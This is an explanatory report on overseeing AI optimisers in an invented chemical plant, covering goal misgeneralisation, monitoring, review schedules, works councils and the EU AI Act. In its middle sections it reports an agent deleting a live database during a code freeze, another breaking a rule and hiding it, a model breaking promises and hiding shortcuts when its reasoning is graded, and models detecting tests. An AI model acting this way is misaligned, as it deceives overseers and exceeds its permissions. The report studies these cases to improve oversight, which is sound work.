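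Suppose a policy in the invented plant receives the energy price as an input, but the price stayed between 40 and 60 euros a megawatt-hour throughout training. More product always meant more income, so the policy may have learned to make as much as the limits allow. If the price then rises to 600 euros, an explicit solver would cut throughput, but a policy that had learned this would keep making 24 tonnes an hour and lose 50 euros on each tonne, or 1,200 euros an hour.

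Engineers can try to correct the fault by varying the conditions in training, which they call domain randomisation. They normally train the policy for the highest average reward across those conditions, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why this may not be enough. Suppose energy costs 600 euros in one simulated hour out of 1,000, and the lowest permitted throughput is 10 tonnes. In that hour, full output loses 1,200 euros and minimum output loses 500, so the wrong goal costs 700 euros. That averages 70 cents an hour over the 1,000 hours, against income of about 12,000 euros an hour. Training could therefore come within 0.01 per cent of the best possible average without correcting the fault.

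The alternative is to minimise the worst *regret*, where regret is the gap between the best possible result in a condition and the result the policy achieves. The 700 euros then count in full, however rare the condition. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can persist after training that nearly maximises the average, but not after training that minimises the worst expected regret. In its grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods were less prone to the problem than domain randomisation, though they did not always find the policy that minimises the worst regret. Neither approach helps with a condition that the simulator cannot produce.

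Games and grid worlds are weak evidence about how often this happens in industry. The policy at ENEOS Materials has run a distillation column for more than four years, which is good evidence of how it behaves in the conditions it has met. Small policies are also easier to test. If a policy reads six sensors, engineers can divide each sensor's range into ten steps and test all one million combinations. With 30 sensors, they could test only a tiny fraction of the 10<sup>30</sup> combinations.

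### A goal in words

A language-model agent has to interpret its goal before it can pursue it. Suppose a shift manager writes, "Make as much as you can tonight without straining the reactor." If the agent takes strain to mean a pressure above 18 bar, it runs the reactor at 17.8 bar. If it takes strain to include the wear that any high pressure causes, it stays at 15 bar, and the company earns 16,000 euros less over eight hours. Both readings are reasonable. Which one the agent chooses depends on what the model learned in training, which the manager has never seen.

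Systems can also disobey clear instructions. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding agent from the software company Replit that deleted a live database without authorisation during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. A forum post, *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?*, describes an agent that received an unexpected response from one of its tools. In its written reasoning, the agent identified an explicit rule and a permitted way to refuse, but it broke the rule and hid this from the user. These incidents do not show how often agents break rules.

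### Learning what the grader wants

Training can also give a model a goal that nobody wrote down. In reinforcement learning for language models, an automated *grader* scores the outputs. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or it might learn to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which Højmark and colleagues call *reward-seeking*. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, nobody can distinguish the two from behaviour alone.

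Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore generated thousands of fictional documents in which the grader preferred one thing and another party preferred the opposite. These included news articles and internal memos. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy follows the preference that its documents attribute to the grader, the model is reward-seeking. The documents needed an opposing party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might infer that users share it.

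The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 model, taken from early to late in one training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Most tests concerned harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints followed the grader more than early ones did, whether the opposing party was users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, European law. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed much less between checkpoints. Training therefore seems to have increased the model's sensitivity to the grader in particular.

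In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership. This is how often the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
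| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about 87 per cent of the time. After it learned from the documents that the grader rewarded honesty, it did so only 9 per cent of the time, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

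Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with a known bias. It gave the expected answer for most of the models they had trained to please a particular party. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that its training had led to cheat on programming tests. On one matter of style, one of these models shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

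The concern that a system will seek reward instead of its stated objective applies mainly to language-model agents. It doesn't apply to an explicit solver, and a small policy that reads only temperatures and pressures is unlikely to represent its grader at all. Suppose a plant's stated objective is to minimize leaks, but the grader used to train the agent counts only the leaks the agent records. An agent that pursues the objective has to prevent leaks, while a reward-seeking agent can also stop recording them. An engineer could review the stated objective regularly without detecting this problem.

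The study does not show that an agent on sale in 2026 would behave like this. It covers one training run of an older model, mostly on short programming tasks, and the trend was mixed on two of the four main evaluations. Other training stages may matter more than reinforcement learning. In an informal update, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind reports that most safety-relevant properties of Google's Gemini models seem to come from earlier stages, in which a model learns from text and worked examples. Newer models may also behave better. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) cites a report that found the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

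### Shortcuts that went unmentioned

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an overseer might read it to look for a wrong goal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that weakened this kind of evidence. The training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, and Google examined how that affected shortcuts, meaning ways to score well without doing the task as intended.

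*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google as reporting that words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent over the course of training. An overseer who counted only the model's admissions would have seen an improvement, even though the features of solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, unmentioned shortcuts went from 11 to 46 for every 100 shortcuts taken at the start.

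In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. Google takes this as evidence that direct pressure on the reasoning made the model stop mentioning shortcuts in the other run. OpenAI researchers had reached a similar conclusion in *CoT Monitoring*. When they based part of the reward on a monitor that read the reasoning, their agents improved at first, but with too much training the agents hid their intentions and kept cheating.

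An explicit solver writes no reasoning, so the finding does not apply to it. A company that buys a finished language model and never retrains it will not cause the problem itself, though its supplier may have. The risk grows if the company trains an agent on how reassuring its explanations are. For example, if operators give a low rating to every log entry that mentions a pressure above 18 bar, training on those ratings might reduce the number of such entries without changing the pressure.

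### When the record cannot settle the matter

Li and colleagues argue that a system's own record may be unable to show whether it still pursues its goal, however honest and complete the record is. They define *drift* as a gap between the goal a system is actually pursuing and the goal that the responsible person or institution has set. The record *σ* contains everything the system can read, including its inputs, states, outputs and logs, and *E* is the environment. Their Proposition 1 concerns two possible runs with the same record but different amounts of drift *δ*:

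$$\delta(\sigma,E)=0,\qquad \delta(\sigma,E')>0$$

A monitor that reads only *σ* has the same input in both runs. It must give the same verdict in both, so it is wrong in one of them. A second monitor that reads the same record does not help.

In the paper's example, a coding agent has to update a service through an alias. If the alias secretly points to another service, the agent updates the wrong one, but its record looks the same. The drifting pressure sensor creates a similar ambiguity. In week 12, the invented plant's record shows 17.8 bar and 25.7 tonnes an hour. Those figures could come from either a reactor at 19 bar with a faulty sensor or a reactor at 17.8 bar with a good sensor and a fresh catalyst. The formula is the same in both plants, but in the one with the faulty sensor, *p* no longer refers to the pressure.

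The proof is valid, so whether the argument matters in practice depends on whether such pairs occur. Li and colleagues accept that someone has to establish this for each system, and that a further observation can remove a pair. If the engineer adds the protective system's pressure reading to the record, the readings differ: 19 bar in one plant and 17.8 in the other. The limit therefore applies to a particular record, and engineers can choose what goes into it.

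The proposition also sets a high standard, because certification in this sense allows no misses and no false alarms. A monitor can be useful without meeting that standard. Suppose a gap of more than half a bar between the original plant model and the sensor is caused by a faulty sensor nine times out of ten. Software that calls a technician whenever the gap appears would waste one call in ten. But it would detect the drift in week 6, at a true pressure of 18.4 bar, well before the gaskets leak.

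Li and colleagues also call human judgement a structural requirement of autonomous AI. This does not follow from the proposition, because a second sensor can supply the missing information. Their case for people rests on a separate premise, that these systems serve human purposes and only people or institutions can authorise or change those purposes. That claim about authority is reasonable, but it is unrelated to what can be learned from a record. Li and colleagues agree that machines can do the routine checking.

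They also prove that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will keep its goal forever, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved unsolvable. This matters little to a plant manager who wants to know about next week, since simulation can check any fixed period for the kind of system in the proof. In practice, though, the simulation is only as accurate as its model of the plant, so somebody still has to check the system while it runs.

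To space these checks, Li and colleagues assume that each decision is correct with probability at least *r*, given that all earlier ones were. A run of *L* decisions is then entirely correct with probability at least *r*<sup>L</sup>. If that figure must not fall below a target *τ*, the longest permissible run is

$$L^*=\left\lfloor\frac{\ln\tau}{\ln r}\right\rfloor$$

With *r* at 0.9999 and a target of 0.9, the invented plant could make 1,053 decisions between checks, which takes just under four days. A weekly check would meet the same target only if no more than about one decision in 19,000 went wrong. But a drifting sensor makes errors more likely every week, so a value of *r* measured in the first week would be too high by the third. Engineers also need an outside reference to measure *r*.

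### Evidence from outside

The simplest outside evidence is an independent measurement. In the BCOOLER building trials, two temperature sensors disagreed by two degrees, a sign that one might be wrong. But a second sensor of the same make on the same pipe may fail for the same reason as the first, so a different type of instrument, or a technician with a calibrated gauge, gives stronger evidence.

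More measurements help only if they bear on the decision. Peng (2026), in *Measurement-Access Risk Frontiers for Autonomous Scientific Control*, makes this precise for automated laboratories. Let *T* be the ideal action and *Y* everything the controller has recorded before it acts. Any rule *a* that uses only *Y* satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(T-a(Y))^2\right]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\left[(T-\mathbb{E}[T\mid Y])^2\right]$$

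The right-hand side is the average squared error that remains when a controller makes the best possible use of its record. A better record can reduce this error, but better software cannot. Peng calls a system *measurement-sufficient* if its best achievable result is within an agreed tolerance of what full information would allow.

Suppose a reactor should run two degrees hotter when the feed is dry and two degrees cooler when it is wet. Wet and dry feed are equally common, and no sensor measures moisture. The controller can do no better than leave the temperature alone, which gives an average squared error of 4. If a moisture test that is right 90 per cent of the time is added, and the controller moves the temperature 1.6 degrees in the direction the test indicates, the error falls to 1.44. Adding another pressure gauge instead would leave the error at 4.

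Peng bases an audit on the theorem. Engineers list what the system records before each action, estimate the remaining error and test how much each extra measurement would reduce it. If no affordable measurement reduces the error enough, they can slow the system down or restrict the conditions in which it runs autonomously. Most of Peng's demonstrations use synthetic data. The theorem also assumes a controller that uses its record perfectly, so real systems will do worse than the bound.

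Engineers can also compare the declared objective with the one a system appears to follow. In the invented plant, a four-degree rise costs 16*w* as a single jump and 8*w* plus 83 euros as two steps, so the jump is cheaper only if *w* is below about 10.4. If a learned policy regularly makes the jump when the declared *w* is 20, it is acting as though reactor strain mattered at most about half as much as the engineer declared. The engineer can find this in the temperature record without examining the policy's internal workings. The comparison does not identify the cause, which might be poor training or a simulator that miscalculated earnings.

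A system's normal behaviour is often consistent with several goals, so the most informative trials are those in which the stated objective and a likely substitute call for different actions. For example, raising the energy price to 600 euros in a simulator shows in a single run whether the system is pursuing income or throughput. Random trials are a weaker test, because a policy that passes 60 of them could still fail in almost 5 per cent of such conditions, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

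Language-model agents pose a further difficulty because they may recognise when they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues show examples in which models treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and chose the answer they expected to look good. Engineers can make trials more realistic, but it is also worth checking the agent's ordinary work against figures it does not produce, such as electricity meter readings and the weight of lorries leaving the site.

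## Who can change an objective, and how quickly?

An electricity meter reading may show that an optimiser has gone wrong, but it helps only if somebody can change the objective. The fourth premise, revision, is that reviewers have the authority and time to do so.

### Five powers over an objective

Authority over an objective includes the powers to write it, approve it, suspend it for a while, revise it and retire it for good. In the invented plant, the process engineer has so far held most of these. A company that buys its optimiser from a vendor might divide them differently:

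| Person | Power | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Writes the default weights and changes them in updates | Has never seen the reactor |
| Integration engineer | Writes the limits and conditions during installation | Leaves when the contract ends |
| Production manager | Approves the objective and each new version | Judges it by throughput and income |
| Operator | Suspends the optimiser | Cannot change any number in the objective |
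| Safety officer | Approves the protective system's thresholds | Does not see the objective |

Nobody on this list has the power to retire the objective.

Suppose the vendor's next update lowers *w*, the penalty for abrupt temperature changes in the reactor, from 20 to 5. The release note mentions a faster response, and the production manager accepts the update. Operators see the temperature jump four degrees at once but think stopping the optimiser would be excessive. The safety officer's thresholds have not changed. If the reactor lining cracks a year later, nobody will satisfy tracing, which requires one person who both understands the system and accepts responsibility for its effects, even though everyone did their job. The production manager is responsible for the reactor but has never heard of *w*, and the vendor, who understands *w*, considers the reactor the customer's business.

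Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm". To avoid this, the company could give one named person, who knows both the reactor and the formula, the power to approve and revise the objective. Baum and colleagues treat writing an agent's instructions as a phase of its operation, in a cycle with action and inspection, so that person also has to stay. An integration engineer who leaves after installation can complete only part of the job.

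The power to suspend can safely be given to more people, as can the power to tighten a limit. An operator who needlessly lowers the pressure limit to 16 bar costs the company about 11,400 euros in an eight-hour shift, whereas needlessly raising it may destroy the reactor. Tightening still needs some care, because conflicting limits can leave an optimiser with no permitted action, as sometimes happened in the BCOOLER building trials.

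Software can enforce part of such a division. In *OperAItor* (2026), an AI agent for chemical processes may change the production rate and the setpoints of eight control loops within fixed ranges, using at most three commands per plan. It cannot retune the controllers, change protection thresholds or bypass the safety instrumented system. Permissions are harder to manage when several agents share equipment. Liu and colleagues, whose agents programmed a sorting station, list enforcing permissions on shared equipment as future work.

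### Goals that get lost, clash or go stale

People with full authority to change an objective will not do so if they don't know it needs changing. Markaj and colleagues describe three ways this happens.

*Lost intent* means that a goal remains only as setpoints and nobody can look up its purpose, as with the 18-bar limit that protected the gaskets. In a *silent conflict*, two optimisers have incompatible goals, and nobody notices until the plant breaks a limit or misses a target. *Stale intent* is a goal that stays in force after its context has changed. If the market price of the invented plant's product drops from 900 euros a tonne to 380 and nobody updates the objective, the optimiser's score still shows earnings of 12,000 euros an hour while the plant loses 20 euros on every tonne, or about 80,600 euros a week at full output.

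Markaj and colleagues argue that existing coordination software does not solve these problems. Bidding systems allocate a resource without recording why anyone wants it, and rule engines detect only the conflicts their designers anticipated. Their own proposal is the Intention Abstraction Layer, software that sits between the people or agents who state goals and the controllers that carry them out. It works in four steps:

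1. A parser turns a sentence into a structured record of the goal, strategy, requirements and context. A language model does the translation, but it may use only terms from an ontology, which is a formal vocabulary for the plant.
2. A consistency monitor compares the new record with every active one and looks for incompatible demands on the same resource at the same time. This step uses ordinary deterministic code.
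3. A transparency module explains any conflict to the operator in plain language and, where it can, suggests a solution.
4. A store keeps current and past intentions with their origins, so that people can update, replace or retire them.

In the test case, the batch needed 92 per cent of peak load, but the energy manager's cap was 80 per cent. The monitor graded the conflict as severe because of the 12-point excess, and the software suggested reducing the batch's demand or delaying it until the cap ended. In the simulation, the original schedule exceeded the cap and the delayed one stayed within it.

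This is about the easiest conflict to find, since two statements about the same quantity directly contradict each other. Three batches that each draw 30 per cent would also break the cap together, though none would alone. The single test scenario did not include such a case.

Markaj and colleagues also limited the software to giving advice, to keep an unpredictable language model away from safety-critical control. But if the production manager and the energy manager both refuse to give way, somebody still needs the authority to overrule one of them.

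The software also does not yet check whether an optimiser's behaviour matches its declared goals. Markaj and colleagues leave this check for later work, along with a step in which operators confirm that the parser interpreted their input correctly. During installation, components can register their own goals, or the software can infer them from setpoints and schedules. Older equipment that cannot register goals would need the second method, which depends on the missing check.

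### How often to review

Reviews have to be frequent enough for people to act before the harm is done. In the worst case, a problem becomes visible just after one review, goes unnoticed until the next, and continues while people decide what to do and put a new objective into force. A schedule is therefore safe only if

$$t_{\text{visible}}+R+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{enforce}}\ \le\ t_{\text{harm}}$$

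Here *R* is the interval between reviews, *t*<sub>visible</sub> is the time until a measurement can reveal the problem, and *t*<sub>harm</sub> is the time until the harm becomes unacceptable.

A weakening cooling pump causes harm quickly. If the pressure climbs 0.2 bar a minute, the plant reaches 20 bar in 11 minutes. The alarm sounds after one minute, and *R* is zero because the alarm works continuously. Reaching the process engineer might take ten minutes and agreeing on a new limit another five, and the solver might need up to five more to apply it. The whole response would then take up to 21 minutes, so no review schedule would be fast enough.

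An automatic limit can act without waiting for anyone. A separate controller could cut the feed as soon as the pressure passes 18.5 bar, which happens after three and a half minutes. People still control the outcome, but beforehand, when they choose the pressure limit and test whether cutting the feed is enough.

Wear is a slow harm. If temperature jumps wear away 0.1 mm of the reactor lining a week instead of the expected 0.02 mm, and the lining has 3 mm to spare, that margin will be gone in 30 weeks. An ultrasonic gauge accurate to 0.3 mm can reveal the extra wear after just under four weeks. If people need two weeks to decide and two more to test and install a new value of *w*, the inspections can be up to 22 weeks apart. Quarterly inspections are enough, and weekly ones would mostly measure the gauge's own error.

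Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, uses a similar idea to calculate how long an AI system can run before somebody has to intervene. When steady drift is the main problem, this "autonomy time" is the system's quality buffer divided by its rate of drift. For the lining, that is 3 mm divided by 0.1 mm a week, or 30 weeks. Azevedo supports the theory mainly with simulations. In a real plant, nobody knows the rate in advance. If the lining wears at 0.2 mm a week, it lasts 15 weeks and the longest safe interval falls to nine, so quarterly inspections could come too late. A company should therefore start with short intervals and lengthen them once it has measured the wear.

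The time needed to enforce a change depends on the type of optimiser. An explicit solver applies a new limit within five minutes. If a learned policy needs three weeks of retraining and testing, it makes 6,048 more decisions under the old limit, at one every five minutes.

Engineers can gain time to change an objective by limiting how far the optimiser may move its setpoints between reviews. This matches the theory of incomplete objectives, in which updating an objective reliably helps only if the machine stays close to the state people last assessed.

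### When to review early

Some changes cannot wait for the next scheduled review. The company can decide in advance which events call for one at once:

- Someone changes the equipment, the feed or the optimiser's software.
- A reason behind the objective lapses, such as an order or a price.
- The protective system or an automatic limit has to act.
- The plant model and the pressure sensor differ by more than half a bar.
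- Operators override the optimiser for the same reason three times in a week.
- The maintenance crew or a neighbour reports a harm that the objective leaves out.

Triggers like these produce some false alarms. If chance disturbances cause an average of one override a week, independently of each other, about 8 per cent of weeks will have three or more. That means roughly four unnecessary reviews a year, which is a small burden.

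Successful overrides hide the problem they correct, so they are worth counting. Azevedo calls this *masking*. In one worked example, an AI agent is right two thirds of the time and a reviewer catches 70 per cent of its errors, so 90 per cent of the final results are right. Anyone who judges the agent by those results overrates its accuracy by 35 per cent. The Monday report in the invented plant should therefore include what the optimiser would have done if operators had not stepped in.

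### Between stopping and letting it run

An operator with only a stop button has a strong reason not to use it. If a stop and restart take seven hours, they cost 84,000 euros at full output. An emergency pressure release costs 340,000 euros, including the day of lost production, so stopping is worthwhile only if the chance of a release is above 25 per cent. Lowering the pressure to 15 bar for an hour costs 2,000 euros, which is worthwhile if the chance is above 0.6 per cent. When the chance is between 0.6 and 25 per cent, an operator who cares about the company's money will do nothing if stopping is the only option, but would lower the pressure if that were possible.

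Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that AI systems should provide *intervenability*, which means that people can temporarily change what an automated process does without shutting it down. Herrmann gives the example of lorry drivers who switch off their emergency braking assistant near motorway entrances, where cars joining the road can trigger it needlessly. Some forget to switch it on again. A button that paused the assistant for a fixed time would prevent this.

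Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by how much planning they require. In the invented plant, the easiest would be to pause the optimiser until a disturbance has passed, followed by setting the temperature by hand for an hour and lowering the pressure limit for a shift. Trying out a limit to see what happens, scheduling quieter fans for the coming nights, and adjusting several units that affect each other would require more planning. Herrmann derived this ranking from psychological theory, and no complete system of this kind exists yet to test.

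The controls should show who is in charge and when the intervention ends, and record the reason for it. Herrmann also wants repeated interventions to lead to a permanent change. If operators lower the pressure every hot afternoon, the engineer should change the objective to account for the weather.

In Herrmann's design, the automation takes over again by itself. *Agentic Problem Frames* (2026) describes a more cautious design, in which an agent that manages industrial equipment acts at once in an emergency and reports afterwards, but needs a manager's approval to restart equipment. Letting the automation resume on a timer is reasonable after a brief disturbance, but after an unexplained rise in pressure it would return the plant to 17.8 bar with the cause still present. If the maintenance crew is working beside the reactor, someone has to confirm that they have left before the automation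 resumes.

Operators with good controls can still be under pressure to keep production running. Herrmann expects many employees to reject an AI system's decision only if their organisation protects or encourages them. The operators at ENEOS Materials who phoned to ask whether they might stop the AI had a stop button, but they apparently lacked that assurance. A company could promise that nobody has to justify the income lost through a cautious intervention, and require the production manager to get the process engineer's agreement before reversing the intervention.

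### Suspending a running plant

Switching off an optimiser does not make a plant safe. Its last setpoints stay in place, so the reactor might remain at 17.8 bar with nothing adjusting them when conditions change. The company needs a fallback that simpler controllers can hold, such as 15 bar, and a tested way of getting there. It also has to plan for the units that use the reactor's product. If the next unit needs 24 tonnes an hour and the reactor now makes 20, a tank holding 40 tonnes covers the shortfall for ten hours.

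Somebody then has to run the plant. Gaube and colleagues call this *handover* and note that it requires enough awareness of the situation to transfer control safely. Operators also need practice running the plant by hand. If ten operators each do this at the invented plant for one hour a month, at 15 bar, the company loses 240,000 euros of income a year, less than the cost of one emergency release. A simulator would be cheaper, but operators using it would not discover that the real fallback had stopped working.

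The crew's manual skill also determines how long an engineer has to correct the objective while the optimiser is suspended. A crew that can hold the plant steady for a whole shift gives the engineer eight hours, but if the crew can manage only 20 minutes, someone must then either shut the plant down or switch the faulty optimiser back on.

### What workers can decide

The maintenance crew bears some of the harm an objective can cause, but holds none of the five powers. In Germany, employees can influence such decisions through a works council, which they elect to represent them. The German Federal Ministry of Justice publishes an English translation of the Works Constitution Act, which gives councils rights of different strength:

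| Matter | Council's right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Plans for technical plants and for work procedures that use AI | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
| Devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance | Co-determination | A conciliation committee decides |
| Accident prevention and health protection under safety law | Co-determination | A conciliation committee decides |
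| Environmental measures | Voluntary agreement | There is no agreement |

If the invented plant were in Germany, the council could comment on the product price or the value of *w*, but the employer would normally decide. The council would have more influence over how often the crew has to change the feed filter, which increases with throughput. It could seek a limit on this work as a health measure, and if it got one, the engineer would have to add a constraint to the objective. The neighbours have no vote in the council, so its rights would do little to reduce the noise.

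The council can also influence the system through its rights over monitoring. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's overview, says employers must reach agreement with the council before they introduce AI capable of monitoring staff. An optimiser that logs which operator overrode it, and when, could well fall under this rule. Engineers need that log to improve the objective, but operators may intervene less if they fear that managers will use it against them. An agreement could allow the log but forbid its use in performance reviews.

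The law also treats expert advice as necessary when a council has to assess AI, and Covington notes that the employer has to pay for it. Without this advice, council members could approve a formula they don't know the effect of.

A works council cannot shut down an AI system itself, because the law forbids it to interfere in management unilaterally, but it can go to court. According to Covington, a labour court may suspend an AI system already in use until the employer has completed the required co-determination.

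These steps can take months. An employee can propose a topic, and if 5 per cent of the workforce supports it, the council must put it on the agenda within two months. Either side can normally end a works agreement with three months' notice. Where a conciliation committee could decide the matter, the old terms apply until new ones replace them. This is quick enough to address a gradual rise in workload but much too slow to address a leaking gasket. An agreement could therefore let the engineer tighten any limit at once and inform the council afterwards, but require the council's consent for changes that add work in the heat.

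German employers complain that co-determination is too slow and sometimes goes too far (Zeitungsverlag Waiblingen, *Arbeitgeber*, 2026). In July, the governing parties promised to make it easier and faster to introduce software, software updates and technical equipment upgrades while respecting works councils' rights (Bundesregierung, *Ein Programm für Aufschwung und Beschäftigung*, 2026). They asked employers and unions for proposals by mid-October. In December, the two sides had a joint position on AI's economic opportunities but not on the role of co-determination (*DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*, 2026).

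A vendor can change an objective through an update, so a faster procedure for updates would have to distinguish a security patch from an update that lowers *w* from 20 to 5.

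## What law and official guidance require

A German works council can influence how one company revises an objective. The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Article 14 requires the *provider*, who supplies the system, to build it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, the company that uses the system, to appoint people to oversee it. Neither article mentions reviewing objectives, so whether such reviews would satisfy them depends on how one reads each clause.

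### Article 14, clause by clause

Paragraph 1 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. A single approval before the optimiser starts would not meet this requirement, but a process engineer's weekly review of the objective and the plant's records might, because it takes place while the optimiser is running.

The purpose of oversight under paragraph 2 is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Reviewing an objective can serve that purpose if the objective covers those risks, but an engineer who checks only whether the plant makes money is not providing the oversight the Act requires.

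Under paragraph 3, oversight has to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out, which could include a regular review of the objective. Greater autonomy calls for more oversight, so a company can't justify lighter oversight by citing an optimiser's independence.

Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

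| Point | Overseers must be able to | Is objective review enough? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it, and detect and deal with anomalies | Partly. Trying an objective on a copy of the software shows how the optimiser behaves, but not that a sensor has started to drift |
| (b) | Stay aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems | Yes, though a warning alone did little in the life-support experiment |
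| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Mostly, if the engineer knows what a given setpoint does to the reactor |
| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to override or reverse its output | No |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Only if a new objective takes effect quickly |

Point (d) is the clearest obstacle to relying on objective review alone, because it requires power over a single decision, whereas a new objective changes every later one. An engineer who learns on Monday that the reactor ran at full output the previous Thursday, with a maintenance crew beside it, is too late to override the decision to run it that way.

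With an explicit solver, revising the objective is less distinct from intervening. An operator who lowers the pressure limit from 18 to 15 bar has changed the objective, and the solver starts to apply the new limit within five minutes. That might count as the "similar procedure" that point (e) accepts in place of a stop button, if someone on shift is allowed to use it. Operators have no such option with a learned policy that needs three weeks of retraining. Both kinds of optimiser also need a tested fallback to halt in a safe state.

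Points (d) and (e) require that people be able to intervene, but not that they check every action. Paragraph 5 supports this reading. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it forbids deployers to act on an identification until at least two people have confirmed it. Nowhere else in Article 14 did the legislators require approval of individual outputs. In the invented plant, an engineer reviews the objective and operators can step in at any time. This arrangement could satisfy Article 14 if the operators have the information and time they need to step in, but Green expects such rules to fail because that condition isn't met.

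### Appointing the overseers

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A production manager who has never heard of the weight *w* isn't competent to approve an objective that contains it, and an operator who isn't allowed to change the limits lacks the necessary authority. The article lets companies organise their own staff, so the process engineer and the operators could share the task.

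Deployers must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. Doing this at night requires someone on site or on call who can recognise the risk.

Organizations that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. In the invented plant, six months of logs would cover about 52,000 decisions. Abrupt temperature changes could wear out the reactor lining there in 30 weeks, so a company that kept only the legal minimum would have deleted the first month of evidence by the time the lining failed. Employers must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work, but this article of the law does not require their consent.

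The Act requires much less for other AI systems. Under the revised Article 4, providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### Which optimisers are high-risk

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since 27 July 2026. It left Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but changed which systems they apply to.

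An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that must undergo an outside assessment under EU product-safety law. Or it can have one of the uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as serving as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. For most industrial optimisers, both routes depend on what counts as a *safety component*.

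Under the new definition, a component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure or malfunction endangers them. The provider determines the intended purpose, but the consequences of a failure depend on the equipment.

Two new paragraphs of Article 6, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), affect whether an optimiser counts as high-risk. Article 6(1a) excludes systems "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, automation, efficiency, convenience, user assistance or quality control. Article 6(1b) still counts such a system as high-risk if its failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety. A typical industrial optimiser therefore starts outside the high-risk group, and whether it stays there depends on how much harm it could do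 by going wrong.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. The software is a safety component if its failure could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion, even though saving energy is not a safety function. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component if the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

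In the same draft, the European Commission counts wrong outputs, drift, late responses and loss of function as possible failures. For a system to count as high-risk, the danger has to be more than theoretical, and a purely financial loss is not enough. If an outdated price in the plant's objective cost the company 80,600 euros a week, that alone would not make the optimiser high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) have limited authority. Their opening chapter says that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published them on 19 May 2026, before the new definition became law, and took comments until 23 July. No final version seems to have followed by early December.

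An optimiser also has to be an AI system as the Act defines it, which means that it infers from its input how to generate its output. Learned policies and language-model agents do this, but explicit solvers are harder to classify. The new regulation contains a list of technologies for the bodies that assess AI, and one entry is AI systems based on search and optimisation. The legislators evidently expect the Act to cover some systems of this kind, but the list does not specify which.

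### A plant, a power grid and a warehouse

Annex III does not list chemical production, so the invented chemical plant has no listed use. But its reactor is pressure equipment, which EU product-safety law covers, and a large vessel at 18 bar would normally need an outside assessment. The optimiser is clearly a component of the reactor if the manufacturer sells it built in, but less clearly so if the company buys it separately to run the whole site. Under the Commission's draft, an add-on or a remote service can be high-risk, but only if it is intended as part of the regulated product.

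The remaining issue is what a failure would do. Suppose a faulty calculation takes the reactor to 19 bar, at which the gaskets leak vapour. If the vapour could injure the maintenance crew, the optimiser is probably a safety component, even though its purpose is to make money. If the vapour is harmless and the company only loses product, the optimiser probably isn't a safety component.

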